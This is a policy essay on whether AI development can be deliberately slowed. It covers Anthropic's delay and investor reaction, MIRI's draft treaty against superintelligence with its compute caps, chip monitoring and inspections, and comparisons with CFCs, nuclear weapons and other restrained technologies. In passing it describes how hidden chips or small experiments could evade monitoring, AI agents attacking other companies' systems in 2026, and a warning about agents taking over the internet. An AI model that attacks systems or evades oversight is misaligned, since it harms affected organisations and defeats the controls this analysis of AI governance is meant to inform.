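Governments and companies may still do more to slow AI than they have so far. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). The estimate covers voluntary measures as well as laws. The forecasters thought such a delay unlikely, but a 19% chance is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition rules it out.

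### What the share price can tell us

Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks when it announced its delay, so the delay looks like a test of the claim that investors punish restraint. Its shares had fallen below the $83 offer price in the previous week. On the morning of the announcement they rose about 8%, to $98.85, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

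Investors clearly did not panic, but they could have disliked the delay without a noticeable effect on the share price. If the delay postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors required a return of 10% a year, the company's value should fall by about 1.1%, or roughly one dollar a share. The shares had already recovered by at least 10% from their low before the announcement, so a one-dollar fall could easily go unnoticed among the other movements. If the price typically moves by 5% a day, a researcher would need about 80 similar announcements to detect an effect that small with reasonable confidence.

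In the announcement, Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, which some investors may have welcomed. Others may have expected a longer delay, or bought shares that morning for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare Anthropic's share price with those of other AI companies over several announcements, including at least one of a delay that cost Anthropic substantial revenue.

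If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the company had given up only a few days of progress, so investors had little reason to punish it. Altman seems to expect more pressure when a company gives up more. He postponed OpenAI's own share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", and said it would be better off doing its safety work while private. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who will also want a return.

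## A proposed treaty against superintelligence

None of the pledges of 2026 would stop a company from training a more capable model. The most detailed plan for preventing this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their draft agreement has fifteen articles and could last for decades. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as one example of what governments could sign.

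The draft defines superintelligence as AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the limits apply to what inspectors can measure, mainly chips and training compute. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so their agreement would probably block transformative AI too.

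### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else had to, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both governments would therefore have to join the treaty and together recruit or restrain nearly everyone else.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and decide which research to restrict, but either government could veto its decisions. The Council could also amend the agreement without the consent of the other countries that had joined.

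Other states would have a reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips or run large groups of them. Taiwan is a difficult case, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

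### What a compute limit does

The draft sets three limits on training. The times in the table assume that each H100 chip runs at 40% of 10^15 operations a second.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 4 minutes to 7 hours |
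| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | More than 5 years | More than 7 hours |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that already exists | Forbidden | More than 6 months | More than 42 minutes |

Sixteen chips at that speed do 6.4×10^15 operations a second, so they need about 1.6×10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume less precise but faster arithmetic and higher chip utilisation. On either estimate, inspectors can leave sixteen chips alone but have to watch a large data centre constantly.

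The ceiling of 10^24 is very low by current standards. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and the threshold in California's AI safety law is 100 times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Before a run that needs approval could begin, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data centre and agree in writing.

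Companies could keep running the models they already have. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the ceiling, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so governments could not withdraw those from use. The limit of 10^23 on further training is meant to stop people from improving existing models much.

### Finding and watching the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to find and register these groups, and must then update the register every 90 days. Owners keep their chips but must give 14 days' notice before moving them. Inspectors also follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, which the concentrated supply chain makes easier. Any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

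The 120-day deadline looks too short by the proposal's own timetable. Governments would find groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by day 100, but would need two years to find the smallest groups. Most chips are at a few large sites, so the register would still cover most of the world's computing power quickly.

But even a small gap could matter. If 1% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have brought to China stayed hidden and were gathered in one place, they could complete a forbidden training run in less than five days.

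At declared sites, inspectors would need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. They could use cameras, measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so restricting sites to slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Scher and colleagues would prefer tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves, but they expect these to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or confirm that the chips were switched off.

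Armies and intelligence agencies would resist such close inspection, for the same reasons that nuclear inspections are hard to agree on. The draft therefore allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but those are also the sites where a government would be most likely to run a secret project.

If a tip suggested a violation, inspectors could demand entry to the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Council would first have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't let members refuse surprise inspections, though no member has ever requested one. Each government would rely heavily on its own spies and satellites, and would probably treat a blocked inspection as evidence of cheating.

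### Why the ban covers research

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 27 times as much compute at the start. In less than six years, a run of that size would match Grok 4.

Three years of progress would also let unregistered groups of sixteen chips do in about ten weeks the training that takes them five years today. To prevent this, governments would have to lower the limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Before long they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

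Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of average progress. Such a jump could make a limit fail before anyone had time to revise it.

For these reasons the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, remains unrestricted. The technical body would decide which research is restricted and could revise those decisions. Many cases would be contentious, because a method that makes it cheaper to train a model that designs drugs may do the same for a chatbot.

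### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban or make cheating harder. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. An American programme already pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards to AI researchers, along with asylum for them and their families.

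In known laboratories, software could scan researchers' code and report banned work without revealing trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Auditors could also work there full time, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power station since 1978. Scher particularly values checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might invent a better method on a few chips, but if it then trained a large model in a monitored data centre, reviewers could find the method in the code.

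The early stages of research are much harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is below the registration limit, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to be sure of a result would often need more chips and run a greater risk of being detected.

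Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI can do research by itself. At present a secret project needs experts as well as chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough that governments could interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. Once AI agents can replace these experts, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

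Even an imperfect ban might slow research a great deal. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If the effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, it would take about 57 years instead of six before developers could train a model as capable as Grok 4 under the ceiling of 10^24. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it could be far too optimistic if AI agents let a few people do the work of a large laboratory.

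### States that refuse or leave

Members would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement and could impose sanctions on them. If a state still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but the state under attack would not have made that promise.

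Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort and would forbid using it to seize territory or overthrow a government. The Council would review each attack afterwards. But it would act only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the Council from condemning that country's own attack.

A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence later. These terms might restrain a small country, but nobody could impose them on the United States or China without risking nuclear war.

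Scher and colleagues cite precedents including a cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, the speaker cautioned that past treaties show that similar measures have existed, but not that the proposed treaty would be normal or easy.

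### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets. The losses could be very large. If better AI would have raised economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, a twenty-year halt would leave the economy 18% smaller than it would have been without the halt.

Slower medical progress would also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented 5% of those deaths, a twenty-year halt would result in 60 million additional deaths. But there are about 8 billion people, so reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these invented figures, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put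 the risk at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept that level of risk from a nuclear power station.

They also reply that the halt would preserve much of the benefit, because people could keep using existing models and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine. This would help where a specialised model is enough, but it would not replace discoveries that need a more capable general model.

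A halt could even slow safety research, if Amodei is right that current models are unusually useful to study for that purpose. Some researchers also hope that more capable AI will do the safety work itself. Scher and colleagues think this might succeed but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because people would have to trust the first such systems before knowing how to make them safe.

Another objection is that enforcement would concentrate power. Two governments would control which AI anyone could build, and one of them is a dictatorship. Officials could track researchers' jobs, read their code and require software that records what they do at work. Scher admits that governments could misuse such tools to repress opponents or suppress legitimate science.

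In reply, the draft compares this danger with the outcome it predicts if nobody intervenes, in which between one and ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built. It calls for narrow powers and other safeguards, but most of the details are still missing. The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its owners can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

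The agreement might also make AI progress more abrupt if it collapsed. The draft lets companies keep their chips, so a government that broke away could resume training quickly. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. At the recent rate of growth in training compute, moving from the treaty's ceiling to Grok 4's level would take almost four years. Safety researchers could lose the chance to study the models in between.

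The Council could reduce this danger by capping chip production. Destroying the chips and factories would be safer, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but it would end most of the AI services people use now. Scher and colleagues mention another option, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's data centres. Neither government's army would easily accept that.

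### Whether governments would sign

Critics attacked the idea of a ban before the draft appeared. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the online magazine Mindplex, called such a ban futile and potentially dangerous.

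The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a halt by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that soon after the statement, the head of Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The draft treaty would require both countries to stop, which addresses the point about China, but it would still delay innovation and require a large bureaucracy.

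In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote that objection and use game theory to examine whether a halt could serve each state's interests. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute. In their model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Each state's best choice depends on how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be, how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner would gain, and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible.

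As in the two-state game described earlier, a shared pause can depend on trust, but in this model, if the states are fearful enough, each pauses whatever the other does. The gap between the states also matters. When they are almost level and care more about losing, both race, while a clear leader may pause even if its rival keeps going in the hope of overtaking it.

Chinese AI is so close behind American AI that the two countries are probably in the range where, in the model, racing is most tempting. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a halt now but expect more as people become more worried. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But Americans' fears would not be enough for a halt if Chinese leaders thought the risk was small. The model also does not cover whether either side could detect cheating.

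Supporters of a treaty expect fear to make governments cooperate. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that any country that understood the danger would want to sign the treaty and help enforce its ban.

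These arguments assume that governments will come to agree about the danger. But a government that believed superintelligence would be catastrophic might still prefer Amodei's slower pace, which costs less and is easier to reverse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best response, or for enacting one now.

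### Conditions in December 2026

Some of what the agreement needs already exists, but several important parts are missing.

| What the agreement needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chip supply that a few governments can control | Largely in place, though Huawei has a separate supply chain |
| Known locations for large data centres | Partly in place: public mapping covers about 44% of the world's AI compute |
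| An international register of chips | Missing |
| Reliable devices that detect forbidden training | Missing |
| AI that cannot yet do much AI research | Probably no longer true |
| Political will in Washington and Beijing | Missing |

Advances in AI undermine one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training and let people run old models freely. By Amodei's account, this was no longer true by September 2026. An agreement signed now would have to control what models do as well as how companies train them, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more invasive measures.

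The proposal was to reach the full agreement in stages, starting with a joint declaration, followed by emergency communications, annual disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The US and Chinese governments made a start on emergency communications in September, when they announced an incident channel. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. They have not agreed to disclose their most powerful systems or give notice of training runs.

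When the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Trump has since rejected global regulation. Xi has called for cooperation on safety, which leaves room for talks, but he has not publicly offered to stop Chinese companies from training larger models.

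## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The draft treaty against superintelligence would require governments to end a profitable business everywhere. They did something similar under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they stopped nearly all use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Unlike human clones, which nobody has ever sold, these chemicals were already in kitchens and factories around the world.

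### How governments ended the trade in CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Talks on international limits began in 1981 and moved slowly. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed on a treaty two years later.

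In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Goods and services that involved CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them. Industries insisted that they had no acceptable alternative. But the chemicals accounted for less than 2% of the $28 billion, so most of that business could survive if a substitute for CFCs could be found.

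In October 1986, eleven months before the treaty, DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. According to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, DuPont came to favour regulation because it was well placed to sell these alternatives. The treaty therefore did not create the substitutes from nothing, but no company had much reason to build factories for a more expensive product while cheap CFCs were legal.

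Richer members of the Montreal Protocol at first agreed only to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. By 1992 they had agreed to stop almost completely by the end of 1995, and developing countries later accepted a deadline of 2010. Members could tighten the schedule quickly because a stricter deadline binds all of them after six months, without a new round of ratification.

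Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Its original text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and planned a later ban on imports of products containing them. A non-member was exempt from the import bans only if it showed that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

A change in the accounting put pressure on exporters too. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a member had a consumption limit of 80 tonnes of CFCs, made 100 tonnes and sold 40 of them to a non-member. Before 1993 its consumption counted as 60 tonnes. From 1993 it could no longer subtract sales to non-members, so its consumption counted as 100 tonnes, which was over the limit. The exporter then had to give up the customer or persuade the customer's government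 to join. India had planned to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join, but the market open to non-members shrank as more countries signed (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*).

Poorer countries also got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund that paid the added cost of switching. The fund had allocated $4.5 billion to 144 countries by June 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That is less than half of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

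The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

Compliance was harder to get where a strong industry wanted to keep its chemical. American farmers used methyl bromide to sterilise soil, especially for strawberries, and won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The exemptions delayed the end of methyl bromide by several years, although it turned out to be fairly easy to replace. The protocol still does not control nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from agriculture. In July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a proposal merely to study it further, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary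 report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

Some producers also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Anyone with a good enough instrument can detect this kind of cheating by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere, without entering a factory or learning a military secret.

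### The cases side by side

The table compares the Montreal Protocol with the main restrictions on other technologies. The grades are rough judgements of conditions while governments were deciding on or enforcing each restriction.

| Case | Private profit | Military advantage | Substitute | Bottleneck | Can outsiders see cheating? | Visible disaster | Capable producers | Length of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
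| Nuclear power (US, Germany) | Large | None | Gas, coal, imports | Few reactor builders | Yes | Reactor accidents | Several countries | US: 36 years without a new start; Germany: since 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons (new states) | None | Very large | An ally's protection | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Often | Hiroshima, Nagasaki | 40 or more states | Over 50 years, with exceptions |
| Nuclear weapons (great powers) | None | Very large | None | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Often | Hiroshima, Nagasaki | Five states | None, only limits on numbers |
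| Biological weapons | None | Small for most states | Nuclear weapons | None | Rarely | Sverdlovsk, long denied | Many states | US: 57 years; Soviet Union: none |
| Human cloning | Small | None | IVF | None | Sometimes | None | Few laboratories | Almost 30 years, perhaps 10 while feasible |
| Embryo editing | Modest | None | Embryo screening | Weak (patents) | Sometimes | The 2018 births | Several companies | About a decade in the US |
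| Autonomous weapons | Large | Large | Piloted drones | None | Rarely | None | Many states | None |
| Landmines | Small | Moderate | Other weapons | None | Often | Civilian deaths | Many states | Over 26 years before anyone left |
| Encryption exports | Large by the 1990s | Access to enemy messages | Foreign software | None | Rarely | None | Over 500 foreign companies | About two decades, leaking from 1991 |
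| AI chip exports to China | Very large | Large | Weaker Chinese chips | Chip factories and their machines | Partly | None | A few companies | Four years, with smuggling |
| CFCs | Moderate | None | New refrigerants | Few producers | Yes, from air samples | Ozone hole | A few companies | About 30 years in rich countries |

Determinists explain this record by arguing that restraint holds only where a technology's advantage is small or slow to arrive. Biological weapons, cloning and CFCs fit this explanation well. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, since dozens of states have gone without them even though having them would have made those states much harder to attack. Many of these states had an ally's protection instead. But the United States also threatened South Korea and Taiwan when they tried to build a bomb, so part of the restraint came from a stronger state's pressure.

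A rival explanation is that restraint holds where governments can control the inputs and detect cheating. This accounts for the failure to contain encryption and for the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons. It does not explain why armies gave up blinding lasers, even though the lasers need no rare material and nobody inspects for them. It also does not explain why the great powers kept their nuclear weapons, even though the materials are scarce and each side could count the other's missiles.

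The two explanations work better together.

| | Inputs controllable and cheating fairly visible | Inputs hard to control or cheating hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage small, slow or replaceable** | Held: CFCs, chemical weapons in Russia and the US | Held: human cloning, blinding lasers, biological weapons in most states |
| **Advantage large and quick** | Mixed: most states have no nuclear weapons and China gets fewer AI chips, but the great powers kept their bombs | Failed: encryption exports, autonomous weapons, the Soviet biological programme |

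The successes in the cell with mixed results are mostly cases where powerful states denied a technology to others. Arms control did cap the arsenals of leading rivals, so being able to control inputs and detect cheating can help rivals agree to limits. But the record contains no example of leading rivals agreeing to give up a technology that each thought decisive.

With so few cases and so many features, other explanations could fit almost as well. The grades also reflect some hindsight. People call biological weapons militarily useless partly because armies gave them up, but Soviet planners kept them and evidently disagreed.

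Changes within a single case are better evidence than comparisons between cases, because more of the other conditions stay the same. The landmine treaty and the mines were much the same in 2025 as in 2015, but the threat from Russia had grown, and five of its neighbours left the treaty. Similarly, American companies became interested in new reactors again when demand for electricity rose. Both changes support the view that restraint weakens as the incentive to abandon it grows. The same effect occurred in reverse with CFCs, where resistance to restrictions faded once companies could sell substitutes.

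### What makes a treaty work

The largest statistical study of treaties gives little support to the idea that an agreement is enough. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights and the environment had no measurable effect on average. The UN's convention on children's rights was even associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

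Outside trade and finance, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

This suggests that detection achieves little without a penalty, as with Syria's use of sarin. Inspections still matter, because governments cannot punish cheating they have not detected. Most of the AI measures that companies and governments agreed on in 2026 are audits, internal checks and communication channels, which are closer to transparency than to enforcement.

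The review has limits as a guide to AI. An average across environmental treaties can hide one that worked very well, such as the Montreal Protocol. Governments may include penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case the apparent effect of the penalties would come from that intention. Trade agreements also have a built-in advantage, because a member that cheats can lose access to other members' markets.

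*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains why that advantage matters. A climate treaty has to attract broad participation, make members comply and require large emissions cuts, and it is easy to achieve one or two of these by sacrificing another. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied perfectly, because it did not require them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts from richer countries, but the United States stayed out, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were 30% above its target.

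Barrett uses a trade dispute as his example of a threat that worked. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel that broke the World Trade Organization's rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

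Members of the Montreal Protocol have hardly needed to carry out their threat either. They first suspended a member's trade rights in November 2025, more than 36 years after the protocol took effect. That member was North Korea, which few countries rely on for trade. A similar threat to cut off chips might persuade most countries to join an AI treaty. It would be much less credible against the United States, which has most of the leading chip designers, or China, which is already building its own supply.

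The weapons treaties also differ on Barrett's three tests. The Biological Weapons Convention has broad participation and bans the weapons completely, but it has no reliable way to make its members comply. Diplomats in Geneva have kept Russia and the United States in the talks on autonomous weapons by asking them for almost nothing.

### Forgotten technologies and unwanted ones

A dozen well-known cases might give a misleading picture, so it would help to have a complete list of technologies that people could have built but did not. The nearest thing is Maas's catalogue of roughly 160 candidates. Maas rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it applies to advanced AI, but describes the ratings as subjective.

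The cases have very different causes. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, though historians dispute how strictly, and Japan had little contact with foreign armies in that period. A Soviet committee cancelled a national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

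A common objection to the list is that people abandoned many of these technologies because they worked badly, cost too much or had no use. It is hard to think of a target that would need Teller's bomb. The United States put copper needles into orbit to relay radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Long-range missiles left little use for nuclear-powered bombers. These projects had feasible technology and a sponsor but ended without a product, which does not show that anyone restrained them.

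Some cases are harder to classify. Around 1900, electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that petrol stored hundreds of times as much energy per kilogram as batteries did. Taste could still have mattered, because fewer buyers meant less money to improve batteries, but it probably did not hold back a superior car for a century.

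Nuclear weapons may be the strongest case in the catalogue. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. Ten states, including South Africa, have built a bomb, so about 70% of the programmes ended without one, though this figure includes governments that only considered the idea.

Another list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates how much people gave up. It puts the value of deliberately cooling the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight, at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented many of the necessary experiments. The list gives a similar total value to trials in which researchers would have infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines sooner.

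Those sums look comparable to what investors expect from AI, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A company can't charge everyone who benefits from lower temperatures, and vaccine makers could not have collected trillions of dollars for ending the pandemic early. In contrast, much of the return on a better AI model goes to its owner, who can use it to pay for lobbying. The figure for nuclear power is closer to a business loss, but it is only $1–10 billion a year.

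The record is therefore biased in both directions. People forget technologies that governments suppressed, because there is no product to remember. They also credit governments with suppressing some technologies that nobody wanted. Suppose governments try to restrict 40 technologies that companies or armies want, and succeed with 20. If historians remember 18 of the failures but only five of the successes, the success rate appears to be 22% instead of 50%. If they recover all the forgotten cases but also count 30 unwanted technologies as successes, the rate appears to be 71%.

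Nobody knows which bias is larger. Searching archives for cancelled projects would correct the first but add more of the cases that cause the second. Counting cases is therefore a poor way to estimate the chance of restraining AI. Choosing technologies by the orders and budgets behind them, before checking whether anyone built them, would help more.

### Preventing invention or preventing spread

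Jeffrey Heninger, who has investigated several of these cases, argues that governments can prevent innovation more easily than proliferation. Most innovation in an industry is clustered in one or a few cities, and a cluster needs skilled people, capital, reliable laws and a prospect of profit. If regulation destroys a cluster, it usually does not reappear in another country. But once a technology exists, others can see that it works and copy the designs.

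The history of nuclear technology gives his view some support. By his count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently, while other countries relied on earlier designs or foreign help. He also thinks American regulation of nuclear power slowed research worldwide, and his evidence is that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. Those countries may have kept the old designs partly because they worked well enough.

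For AI, the argument is a reason to act before companies train a dangerous model. It also implies that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies, which learn partly from American models, could soon catch up but might then slow down.

The simultaneous inventions that determinists cite, such as the telephone, are evidence against Heninger's view. AI already has at least two large research clusters, and researchers in the Chinese one publish original methods as well as copying others. Heninger's view also depends on talent and money leaving AI during a long pause, which would slow the search for cheaper training methods. AI agents that can do research would make this slowdown less likely, because they could continue the search after human researchers left.

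Most of Heninger's examples are pauses of about fifty years. He considers them useful evidence about a century-long pause, but not about a thousand-year one.

### Where AI falls

| Feature | Frontier AI | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Larger than in any other case | Whether the profits will justify the spending |
| Military advantage | Probably large | Whether it would be decisive, and whether the winner could control the AI |
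| Substitute | Partial: existing models and specialised systems | Whether AI that only assists people could compete |
| Bottleneck | Strong: advanced chips and the machines that make them | How soon better training methods and Chinese factories will weaken it |
| Visibility of cheating | High for large data centres, low for small experiments | Whether inspectors could identify forbidden training without seeing military secrets |
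| Visible disaster | None yet, though AI agents attacked other companies' systems in 2026 | Whether such incidents are a sign of worse to come |
| Capable producers | A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese | How fast followers would advance with nobody to copy |
| Length of restraint | A few days, by one company's choice | Whether Anthropic's delay has slowed the industry at all |

On these grades, AI belongs with nuclear weapons and chip exports, where the technology gives a large advantage and governments can still control the inputs. AI also has much more private money behind it than nuclear weapons did. American companies' sales of CFCs in 1987 would be worth about $1.5 billion in today's money, and Nvidia now sells that much to data centres in less than two days. Chemical companies also had other products to sell if they lost CFCs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have little besides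 AI.

The dispute over control matters most, because its answer could move AI to another cell. If the winner of the race could not control what it built, there would be no military advantage to give up, as in Grace's game where everyone loses if anyone builds. If the winner could control it, AI would resemble the great powers' nuclear weapons, which none of them has given up. Officials can act without settling this question, but those in Washington and Beijing would need to reach roughly the same answer.

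AI could also become harder to restrict if more producers were able to build it. If better methods let small companies train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, AI would be more like encryption, where controls on inputs failed.

A disaster might make agreement easier, but the ozone hole was unusually helpful because it appeared before most of the harm, had one clear cause and threatened every country. Even so, ten years passed between its discovery and the deadline for rich countries to stop making CFCs. Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet covered 6 to 12 months. An early AI accident might also affect only one country or company, and competitors could blame it on carelessness and say they are more careful.

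Scientists could also tell governments fairly precisely how much of each chemical was damaging. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* draws on later work by Barrett to explain why a clear threshold helps. If every country knows where disaster begins and that one cheat would take everyone past that point, each has a reason to comply as long as the others do. When the threshold is uncertain, each country can assume that a little more is still safe. Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it becomes catastrophic, so any company can claim that its next model is below the threshold.
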